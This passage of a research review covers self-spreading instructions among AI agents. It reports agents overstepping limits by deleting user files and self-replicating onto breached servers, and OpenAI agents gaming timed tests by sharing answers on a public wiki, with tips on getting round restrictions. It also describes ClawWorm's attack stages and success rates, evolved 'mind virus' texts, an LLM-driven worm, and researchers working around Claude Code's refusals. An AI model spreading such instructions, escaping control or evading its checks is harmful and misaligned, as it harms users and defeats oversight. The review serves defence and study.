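| Human approval of bulk sending | Recipients | 30 to 15 on average, if people stop half | 0.6 |

*Training* makes agents less likely to obey injected instructions. Early versions of GPT-Red found an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, much like the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied. It worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals, so the model did not become safer just by doing less.

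The 0.05% figure is too low here because a self-copying instruction normally reaches an agent indirectly. OpenAI's latest models resist indirect injection more than 97% of the time on several benchmarks covering developer tools and browsing, so the table uses 3%. At that rate, an infected agent in the invented company would need to reach more than 83 people to keep an outbreak going.

These benchmarks measure prompt injection in general, and attacks designed to copy themselves may do better or worse. OpenAI has since added self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red pursues when it trains future models. That should further reduce the copying share for those models, but not for agents on older or cheaper ones. If a quarter of a company's agents still ran on a model that obeyed 40% of the time, the copying share would still be 10% even if the others always refused.

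*Limits on outgoing messages* work even when an agent has already obeyed the instruction. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer support worker whose employer limits the refunds and gift cards they can give out, because it expects some customers to mislead them. An email agent could similarly be limited in how many people it writes to each day. Limiting only the number of recipients per message would not stop Morris II, which spread through ordinary replies to one person at a time.

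A company can also restrict what its agents may send. Cross recommends that software check that one agent's output has the expected structure before it enters another agent's instructions. A booking agent might be allowed to pass on only a date, a time and a name, which leaves no room for a copied paragraph. Such restrictions reduce the copying share and suit agents that exchange bookings or orders, but they would be useless for agents that write letters.

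*Human approval* of bulk messages reduces the number of recipients when the approver refuses. Cross would require approval for bulk messages and for changes that overwrite shared code, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* would require it for data exports and destructive operations. If an agent is asked to book one training session and then tries to email 30 colleagues, the approver has good reason to refuse. But the approver would probably notice nothing wrong with a single reply that quotes the original email underneath.

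Approval would help even less in Word, where the infected file often spreads because a person decides to share it. That person already has a chance to stop it but can't see the white text. It would be better to intervene before Copilot reads the file. Software could remove text that the user can't see, or show it to them first. This would lower the reading share for Måløy's version of the attack, but it wouldn't stop an instruction in visible text.

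## Infection through an agent's memory files

An instruction that reaches an agent's memory file can outlast the message that carried it. In 2026, two groups of researchers created texts that entered these files and spread to other agents. One group made a worm that runs an attacker's programs. The other made "mind viruses", which are ideas and habits that agents adopt and pass on, including some that are of no use to an attacker.

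Both groups worked with OpenClaw or an imitation of it. OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into a personal agent. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot (The Hacker News, *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files*, 2026). It runs on the owner's computer, where it can read files and run programs. It also connects the model to lasting memory, a scheduler and messaging services (*Agents of Chaos*). *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the project's own count of over 40,000 active copies, while *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 220,000 deployed copies.

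### How an infection outlasts the message

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw keeps several memory files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, AGENTS.md contains its working rules, and MEMORY.md holds facts about its owner. The agent updates these files when it learns something new, such as its owner's preference for morning flights.

An agent may read a group chat message that tells it to follow a new rule. The effect ends with the session unless the agent writes the rule into AGENTS.md, in which case the software loads it in the next session along with the owner's own rules. Deleting the chat message then doesn't remove the rule. The model trusts everything in the file as its owner's wishes, although the file doesn't record who asked for each line. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*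 (2026) points out that the software doesn't check the integrity of these files. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) adds that a rule's origin is hard to trace once the original message is gone.

*MemHarmBench* (2026) separates three steps: the agent reads hostile text, keeps it in memory, and later lets it influence a decision. Wang and colleagues measured the second and third steps on a live copy of OpenClaw with access to Gmail and to the payment service Stripe in test mode. In one scenario, they had the agent record the false claim that its owner regularly refunded customers in bulk. In a later session, the agent received a vague request for the usual refunds and issued them without asking for confirmation. It had asked for confirmation when the false claim was not in its memory.

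Agents saved such false memories in 75% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 98–100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When the researchers put the false memory into the file themselves, the agents then did the harm in 80–100% of runs, compared with 10–37% when nobody had tampered with their files. The saving rates may overstate how easily a stranger could plant a false memory, because the researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, a channel that owners themselves use.

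*ZoneClaw* (2026) tested whether claims from outside content would enter an agent's memory and affect its later work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the claims in 63–100% of trials, depending on the scenario, and they distorted later, unrelated tasks in 53–100%. Each setting had only 15 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the attack worked more often than not.

### ClawWorm, from one chat message to the next agent

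Zhang and colleagues first published their attack in March 2026 as ClawWorm and later renamed it AgentWorm. It has four stages:

- **Entry.** An infected agent meets another in a shared chat and recommends a change to its setup. The change may be in the message itself, on a web page or in a *skill*, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities.
- **Persistence.** The second agent writes the attacker's instructions into AGENTS.md.
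- **Action.** At the next start, the software loads the file and the agent carries out the attacker's task.
- **Onward spread.** The same file tells the agent to recommend the change to others it meets.

The attack exploits an agent's trust in other members of a chat. A newcomer often has good reason to take setup advice from a longer-standing member.

Zhang and colleagues ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer, connected only by a simulated chat service. They infected the first agent by hand and left any further spread to the agents. An infected agent could make three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. The researchers tested three routes of entry and three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, using up its computing power and fetching further commands from the attacker. They ran 50 trials of each combination on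 each of five models, 2,250 in all. They counted a full success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the task after a restart and passed the instructions on.

| Model | Saved the instructions | Carried out the task | Passed them on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
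| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |
| Average | 77% | 69% | 73% | 63% |

Agents running Kimi-K2.5 often saved the attacker's instructions and then blocked the harmful task after the restart. Some of them still passed the instructions on, so an agent could infect others without its owner seeing any damage. The first attempt succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 in 22% of trials, and two further attempts raised the success rate to 40%.

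Skills were the most effective route, with a success rate of 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The researchers had installed some skill packages in advance, which may have raised the rate for skills. Through direct messages, the full attack succeeded against GLM-5 in 62% of trials when the harmful task was to collect information, but in only 16% when it was to fetch commands. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the choice of task made no difference.

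In 90 further trials, the instructions stayed in every agent's memory file through five restarts, and the agents repeated the harmful task after 78–90% of restarts, depending on the route. The attack also spread through several agents in a row. In tests that stopped after five steps, the average chain was 4.8 steps long through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Chains through direct messages were shorter because each agent reworded the instructions and made them vaguer. With skills and web pages, every infected agent points to the same original, so the instructions stay intact, but defenders could stop new infections by that route by taking down the original.

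Zhang and colleagues estimated the reproduction number at 2.0 to 4.2, but they assumed that each infected agent reaches five others per round. The weakness also exists outside OpenClaw. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program that scans skills for dangerous commands.

### The "mind virus" experiments

Researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, published *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues) on 10 August 2026. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To create texts that spread this way, the researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite a pool of candidates, measured how well each one spread, and had the model rewrite the most successful for the next round. This usually took nine rounds for the first experiment and up to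 14 for the second. The researchers chose Kimi because Claude models refused to write such texts.

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project and could send each other private messages. One agent's instructions included a text promoting a cause, and that agent could only send messages. Afterwards, another model read the notes each agent had left for its future self and counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly argued for the cause.

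The harmless causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, generally spread more easily than the harmful ones. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. A text calling for AI supremacy over humans spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those using Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents abandoned their work and wrote scripts to keep the idea going, although seriously harmful actions were rare. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, the texts seldom spread further.

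The second experiment tested longer chains in an imitation of OpenClaw. Two agents talked for ten turns each, and then the software erased the conversation. If the second agent had become infected, it then talked to a new agent, and only its files could carry the text forward. Some causes survived ten steps, but many changed. A text about American dominance turned into advice about the Linux systems that the agents ran on. Another lost its demands for AI rights and kept only the practice of treating the next agent as a real mind. Agents had mixed the texts with OpenClaw's default personality and retold them in their own words. The texts that lasted best included instructions to copy at least part of them exactly.

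Four more texts each included an instruction to advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly label saved code, delete files from a user's home folder, or run an unknown installation script. All four were still spreading after 20 steps, the longest test, although the researchers had made this easier to study by wiping every file except SOUL.md between steps. The Hacker News describes one case of deletion, in which Haiku 4.5 agents wiped a home folder containing login credentials and a coding project.

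How often the text spread depended heavily on where an agent saved it. Agents that had it in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of attempts, which would put the reproduction number above 1 if each met two new agents. Agents that had saved it in another file succeeded in only 17%. The software did not load those other files at the start, and in 68% of attempts the infected agent did not pass the text on.

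### Why an agent passes a text on

A text that persuades agents to take up the cause of whales can spread among them even though nobody profits from it. Its survival depends only on whether the agents that read it save it and repeat it. An attacker might exploit this.

With both the cryptocurrency text and the deletion text, the agent accepted the action because it had accepted the reason for it. In one conversation, the agent that received the cryptocurrency text liked the idea that agents who lose their conversations could still build a tradition by leaving each other messages, though it was not interested in the currency. It saved the whole text, added a note that it was choosing to continue the tradition, and created the advertisement as part of the bargain. The deletion text gave a more practical reason by presenting the user's files as rubbish somebody else had left behind.

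Selection can then make a text spread better without anyone designing the changes. Agents made small changes to what they copied over the 20 steps, and changes that put off the next agent died out. Those that survived included softer wording and the name of an agent that had vouched for the text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested copies from the end of the chains, some versions of the cryptocurrency and installation texts spread better than the originals.

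Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers how harmful values could gradually spread without an attacker if agents build up a long-term memory, because of which memories the agents keep. Developers would find this hard to test for, since they can't easily reproduce the long history behind such a memory. The mind virus study supports only part of this argument. Its texts evolved, but the researchers had planted them and selected them for their ability to spread.

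Many of the texts mention consciousness, protocols and "resonance", but these themes explain less about why the texts spread than they seem to. Most of the themes were about as common in texts Kimi had just written as in those that had survived selection. They probably reflect how language models imagine a self-spreading idea. Removing them weakened the harmful texts on average, but some texts spread well without them.

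### Whether one paragraph of warning is enough

Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to the target agents' SOUL.md, warning them that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and telling them to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This cut the spread of the four action texts to near zero. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to clean up its own file.

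The researchers then tried to breed texts that could overcome the warning. They ran 15 rounds against Haiku 4.5, with more than 150 candidates, and showed Kimi the failed conversations so that it could adapt. No text spread beyond one step. The warning seems likely to hold up because the successful texts all depended on an explicit request to pass them on, which is what the warning describes. Agents soon stopped spreading texts without such a request.

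But Kimi was not a very strong attacker, since it had also failed to write a deletion text that worked on *unwarned* Haiku agents. The researchers got one only by switching to Anthropic's Claude Code, after working around its refusals. They did not report trying that stronger method against the warning, and they say that a text built on a jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its rules, might get past it. The experiment therefore shows that the warning stops the kind of text Kimi writes, at least with one model, but it is much weaker evidence that the warning would stop a skilled attacker.

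Written warnings were far less effective against ClawWorm. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of rules on four of their models. Without the rules, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%, and also forbidding the agent to change its own files at a stranger's request reduced it to 37%. Because the warning and the hostile instructions were in the same file, the agents often gave them equal weight and followed whichever was more specific.

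The mind virus warning may have worked better because it names the instruction to spread the text, which every self-spreading text must contain. But the two studies used different models, and ClawWorm could enter through skills and had several attempts. Neither group tested the mind virus warning against ClawWorm, which would help separate these explanations.

Resistance to self-spreading texts doesn't protect an agent from other false memories. When researchers put a mind virus into Sonnet 4.6's SOUL.md, the model removed the text and alerted the other agent without having been warned. But the same model saved and acted on false claims in *ZoneClaw*'s tests. An attacker who needs to corrupt only one agent can leave out the request to spread, which is the most obvious warning sign.

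### Protecting the files themselves

As a defence, Wang and colleagues told agents to wait for their owner's approval before changing their files. The share of false memories and identity changes that got into the files fell from 87% to 5% on average. But the share of legitimate updates, such as a new refund policy, that got in also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13%, depending on the model. An owner could still approve the legitimate ones, but would have to review nearly every update, and a plausible false one might get through.

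OpenClaw's stricter *sandbox* runs the agent's tools in a temporary space and discards any changes to AGENTS.md when the session ends. The sandbox stopped ClawWorm in every trial. Blocking dangerous commands was much less effective, because agents still saved ClawWorm's instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configurations on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the sandbox does little good if owners have to find the option themselves.

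The sandbox would also discard useful changes to the same file. One compromise is to lock the files that the software loads as instructions and let the agent keep its notes elsewhere. The drop from 55% to 17% in the mind virus experiment suggests that this would slow an infection considerably, though a note can still mislead an agent that looks it up.

### How closely the experiments resemble real use

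ClawWorm ran on the real OpenClaw software, but in an unusually quiet chat. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, where other messages would divide the agent's attention and people might notice a strange request. They tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the 63% is weak evidence about agents that use those companies' models.

The mind virus chains were more artificial. The agents started in nearly empty workspaces, with little to do except talk to the partner the software assigned them. Agents with a coding task spread the texts less, mostly because infected agents focused on their project files and failed to pass anything on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. Susceptibility also depended on the model, though not simply on how strong it was. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5 in the chains,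 while Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network used by many OpenClaw agents, but could not evolve a text that spread past the first agent it infected. Other posts distracted the agents, and infected agents wrote versions too diluted for others to adopt. The researchers had some success only when they stopped trying to persuade the agents and used an installation script to overwrite SOUL.md directly. With Gemini 3 Flash, that version spread to the next agent about 60% of the time.

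The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. The texts take a lot of work to develop and often fail on other models. Attackers also usually have easier options. If a team of agents shares one computer, taking over a single agent may be enough, and on a public website an attacker can post the same message many times.

This could change as companies give sensitive permissions to specialised agents that outsiders can reach only through other agents. A self-spreading text might then be the only way to attack those agents. The text could also be hard to remove, because infected agents can reinfect those an operator has cleaned. The operator would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or make them resistant first, perhaps with a warning like the one in the study.

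## An experimental AI worm that spreads between computers

Unlike a self-copying instruction, a worm can infect a computer that has never run an agent. Until recently, though, each worm attacked only the few software flaws its programmers had chosen. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it finds. In a week without human direction, it copied itself onto an average of 20 of the 33 computers in a closed test network.

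### How the prototype spread

The worm is an agent made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools, notes and guidance. It looks for computers it can reach, chooses one, searches it for a weakness and tries to gain administrator access. If it succeeds, it copies the program to that computer and starts a second agent, which looks for its own targets. If it fails, it changes its plan or moves on. The copies coordinate without an orchestrator, reserving targets so that no two attack the same machine and sharing any passwords they find.

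Guan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Toronto, withheld the model's name and much of the design so that criminals could not rebuild the worm. The model dates from 2025 and is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download it. It fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, the kind of processor that runs AI models. Other researchers had dismissed such small models as too weak for this work, partly because they lose track of passwords they have found and repeat failed attacks. The program compensated by dividing the job into short stages, keeping notes and supplying reference material when relevant. It also included ready-made tools for copying the worm, because the model made too many mistakes when it did the copying alone.

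The test network imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras, all simulated in software. The researchers gave each machine at least one known weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. In each of 15 runs, the worm started from one infected machine and had seven days to spread.

| Stage | Average number, out of 33 machines | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
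| Found the weakness | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Gained an administrator's control | 23.1 | 44% of attempts |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 88% of the machines it controlled |

The paper reports that the worm took control of 73.8% of the machines, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Most failed break-ins came from errors in the attack code the model wrote, not from a bad choice of target or method. The worm still spread widely because different copies kept trying the difficult machines until one succeeded. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network.

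Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. The test network had no internet access, and the worm drew on a library that the researchers had prepared, although *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it read fresh security advisories online in real time. An attacker could still keep a worm up to date by adding documents to its library, without retraining the model.

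### What an agent needs to survive on its own

A self-copying instruction can use the model, computer and permissions of the agent it infects, but a worm has to bring these with it or find them on each new machine. It needs a copy of its program, access to a model, computing power to run the model, a way into other machines, and money or stolen resources to keep going.

The Toronto worm broke into machines and copied its program by itself, but the researchers supplied the computing power. In the main runs, the model ran on 30 GPUs outside the test network. Each copy's requests to the model went back along the chain of infected machines to the first one, which passed them to the GPUs. Disconnecting that first machine would have cut every copy off from the model, although the paper describes a worm with no single point of failure. Guan and colleagues warn that a real worm with few GPUs might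 spread more slowly.

In a separate test of the missing step, agents received the administrator passwords for machines with GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts, they set up a working model there and started a new copy of the worm. The evidence that the worm could run on stolen computing power therefore comes from two experiments that each tested part of the process.

Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional infection at zero, because the victims' machines would do the computing. In the main runs, the researchers paid for the computing, but the cost was probably small. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rental price of $1–2 an hour for one of the two types of GPU used. At that price, 30 GPUs would cost about $5,000–10,000 for the week, or $16–33 for each machine the worm copied itself onto. An attacker could afford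 this without stealing any computing power.

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, had shown in May that an agent could copy its own model to the computers it broke into. They started an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to a server in Finland. The copy in Finland then reached a fourth machine, in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had arranged for each copy's next target to be at a known address.

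| Requirement | Guan and colleagues' main runs | Air and colleagues' chain |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The worm copied it | The agent copied it |
| Model | It stayed on the researchers' GPUs | The agent copied it |
| Computing power | The researchers supplied it | The researchers chose targets with GPUs |
| Access | The worm broke in through planted weaknesses | The agent broke in through planted weaknesses |
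| Money | The worm did not need any | The agent did not need any |

Outside a laboratory, a worm that carries its model would have to find machines that have suitable GPUs and that it could break into. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle. If it found none, the worm could try to rent computing power, but it would need money and an account with a provider.

### How well models can copy themselves

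The UK's AI Security Institute tests these skills one at a time. Its tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. The tasks are simplified, and the institute thought models were still unlikely to complete the whole sequence undetected in the real world.

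Air and colleagues tested the break-in and the copying as one continuous task. Claude and GPT models can't copy themselves this way because their developers keep the model files private, so they had to install a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
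| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (August and November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The published headline rates exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B. But refusals are weak protection with an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove its safety training. The rise from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart matters more, and developers have since released stronger models.

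The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where a successful intruder would find them, which is rare on real servers. Qwen3.5-122B also did worse against later targets in a chain, with success rates of 9% at the second and 6% at the third. But an agent can try more than once, and at a 6% success rate, a copy needs to attack about 17 different machines to produce one new copy on average, which is a reproduction number of 1.

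*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". The review, published in October, considers two studies from 2025 with conflicting results and covers models only up to the middle of that year. Its rating is now out of date on ability, because models in the 2026 experiments broke into machines and copied themselves under easy conditions. The review's doubts about whether laboratory results carry over to real networks apply to these newer experiments too.

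The Toronto and Palisade researchers both instructed their agents to spread, so their experiments don't show whether agents would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own model files in 35–80% of trials, but only after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. For now, the likelier danger is that a person releases such a worm deliberately, because the agent then needs only the ability to spread and no motive of its own.

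### Whether patching can stop such a worm

WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, depended on one flaw in Windows, which companies could close by installing a patch that had been available for months. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, argues that "there is no longer a single software fix" against a worm that can switch to another weakness, and that a defender would need "a perfectly secure system" (*Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

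Papernot is right that no single fix would be enough. Many of the weaknesses in the test network were setup errors, such as default passwords, which no patch corrects. But defenders can limit the damage without perfect security. The prototype used only publicly known kinds of weakness, so each weakness a company fixes removes a possible way in. Even after a week, the worm had failed to copy itself onto about 13 of the 33 machines, although every machine had a planted weakness and none had antivirus software.

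Several outside experts doubt that the worm would do as well on a real network. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and can set off security alarms. Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in testing companies' defences, told Goldman that real companies have monitoring and login barriers that the test network lacked, and that a worm that brings its own model has to move very large files, which defenders could notice. He expects defenders' advantage to shrink as models get smaller.

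Air and colleagues are less confident about detection, because companies that work with AI move such files routinely. They cite a 2024 finding that the median company took ten days to detect an intrusion. The Toronto worm reached half its network in about five days, so a typical company with a network that open would have found it too late. Most networks are harder to cross, but O'Reilly still calls the research "an important warning sign". Lahav advises companies to patch as many flaws as they can. Ari Herbert-Voss, head of the security company RunSybil, told Goldman that most organisations have more flaws than they can fix, so they need to know which ones would give an attacker control.

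### What ordinary defences would still do

The worm exploits misplaced trust between computers. In the test network, every machine could connect to every other, and a password found on one sometimes worked on another. *Segmentation* divides a network into parts with few connections between them. If the 33 machines had been split into three groups of 11 with no connections between groups, an outbreak that began in one group could have infected at most 11 machines. Real companies need some connections between groups, but they can guard a few connections more closely than hundreds. On their lab's website, Guan and colleagues say that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach.

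Requiring a fresh login for each request makes it harder for a worm to move between machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching all still block the worm's routes. These measures don't depend on whether a person, a fixed program or a language model chose the attack.

An AI worm also has a weakness that older worms lacked. A copy on a camera or an ordinary office computer can't run the model itself, so it can't plan further attacks once it loses its connection to a GPU. The Hacker News (2026) therefore advises companies to separate machines with GPUs from the rest of the network. Otherwise, one captured machine could run the model for every infected device that can reach it.

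Monitoring would have caught this prototype fairly easily, because Guan and colleagues gave it no way to hide and it reused stolen passwords on one machine after another. They warn that a criminal's version might be harder to detect, so their results are a poor guide to how long a real worm would go unnoticed.

As with the mind viruses, surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines, so a company has to isolate all the infected machines before it restores any. It also can't rely on security software running on an infected machine, because the worm has administrator control there. In the tests, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attack. The researchers expected to lose control of anything inside the simulated machines, so they contained the worm with barriers in the software underneath, where it could not change them. A firewall on separate equipment gives a company similar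 protection.

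## Public websites where agents meet: Moltbook and DSEwiki

A company can put firewalls between its own machines, but if its agents use the open web, they can still meet other agents on sites the company doesn't control. In early 2026, agents met on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a database fault let outsiders rewrite what the agents read. That May and June, agents belonging to OpenAI met without permission on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers, and left thousands of messages for each other.

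### One database behind a million accounts

Agents on Moltbook posted, commented and voted, and built up a reputation score called karma. Many of them ran on OpenClaw, the personal agent software whose memory files ClawWorm attacked. The owner gave the agent a link to Moltbook's skill, which contained instructions for registering and for returning every few hours to read the site and fetch new instructions. When it registered, the agent received a secret key that served as its password. Every visit exposed the agent to indirect prompt injection through strangers' posts.

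Moltbook's founder said he had not written any of its code and had left the work to AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that at the end of January the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. Sharing such a key is normally safe because the database has its own rules about what a visitor may see or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read the whole database and alter it.

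The database held about 1.5 million agents' keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Wiz lists 29,631 addresses from a sign-up list for a future product and records for more than 17,000 owners, which together exceed 35,000, perhaps because many of the owners' records contained no address. With an agent's key, an attacker could post and send messages as that agent. The keys did not give access to the computers the agents ran on, but some of the private messages contained keys to other services, including OpenAI's, which a thief could have used at the owner's expense.

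The ability to change posts was more dangerous than the leak. Wiz tested it by rewriting an existing post, and an attacker could have put hostile instructions into the site's most popular posts. An agent that trusted a post because of its author's karma would have been trusting text the author never wrote. The instructions would not have needed to copy themselves to reach more agents, because agents came to the posts on their own. If 10,000 agents read a rewritten post and 2% obeyed it, a single edit would hijack 200 of them.

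Those agents could have belonged to 200 different people. Moltbook was a decentralised group, since the agents' owners chose their own models and permissions and nobody could stop all the agents at once. One owner's mistake would normally have affected only that owner's agents. But all the agents relied on one database for what other agents had written, who had written it and how far to trust the writer, so a fault in that database could affect any of them, regardless of owner.

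Because the fault was in the site that all the agents shared, repairing the site fixed it for all of them. Wiz first contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last fix was in place by 01:00 the next morning. After the first two fixes, outsiders could no longer read the most sensitive tables, but they could still change posts. Wiz noticed this at 00:31, and the maintainer fixed it 13 minutes later. But the repairs could not undo the effects of anything agents had already read, and an instruction that had reached an agent's memory file would have stayed there. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly found the same fault independently, so attackers could have found it too.

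### How much of Moltbook was really agents

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. One person could register millions of agents with a simple program, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The figures don't quite support that, because they show that some people registered a great many accounts but not who wrote the posts. Many of the accounts may never have posted, and a few owners with huge fleets could account for most of the 1.5 million. An agent in a fleet of thousands may also choose its own words. Wiz established that neither readers nor the site could tell whether a person or an agent had written a post, which made Moltbook poor evidence of how agents behave when left to themselves.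 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was struck by agents discussing how to speak privately, but a person could have written any of those posts or told an agent to.

This uncertainty also makes security harder. On a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss, one speaker argued that defenders are "flying blind" if they can't tell whether an agent is acting by itself, on a person's orders or for an attacker. Each case needs a different response. For example, the site can ban a person who posts as an agent, but if an agent has been hijacked, its owner needs a warning.

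Wiz reported no attacks through the open database, but said the exposure cast doubt on all posts, votes and karma scores from that period. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook in which persuasive texts failed to spread, but those texts were ordinary posts that had to compete for attention. Somebody who could rewrite every popular post would not have faced that competition.

### How DSEwiki became an answer sheet

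DSEwiki had let anyone edit its pages since 2001. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* ("How OpenAI's agents took over a wiki in Graz") that it belongs to Helmut Leitner, who runs a collection of wikis from Graz in Austria, although news reports called it a German site. People had made only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

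Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the agents' messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their report on 4 September 2026. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters broke the story the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

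OpenAI had given the agents timed questions about published statistics, such as wages in US census data. It intended the agents only to read the web, but they found that they could write to some old wikis. The first round allowed plenty of time, but the limit later fell to 30 seconds and eventually to 13. Cornelißen explains that later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier ones, so they could use the answers that earlier agents had posted. One agent posted a figure for Nevada and the order of the questions. Another, with 30 seconds for the same question, reported giving the same figure instantly.

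Nobody had told the agents to work together. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes how they settled on a meeting place, asked each other for answers, built tools and left instructions for later agents. Those later agents could therefore start with a list of answers and advice on what to do next, including some on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. None of this material came from OpenAI.

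The wiki worked as a memory file that many agents shared and any stranger could edit. The agents trusted it because the messages seemed to come from others with the same task and because the advice helped them finish. An orchestrator trusts a false error message in much the same way. As far as anyone knows, no attacker was involved, but a visitor could easily have posted wrong answers or hostile instructions under a name like the agents' own, and agents working inside OpenAI's test would have read them.

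It isn't clear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that they may have learned to go there in training, though OpenAI would have to confirm this. Developers train agents partly by reinforcing whatever they did in successful attempts, so if agents that visited the wiki scored better, the model could have learned to go there. New agents would then have known where to look without being told, and emptying the wiki would not have removed that knowledge.

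### Why the published counts differ

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts all 18,000 messages on DSEwiki. Other accounts make clear that this total covers six wikis, four of them on Leitner's site. Most of the published figures are compatible once it is clear what each one counts:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 | Posts on all six wikis, 11 May to 2 July |
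| About 17,000 | Posts on DSEwiki |
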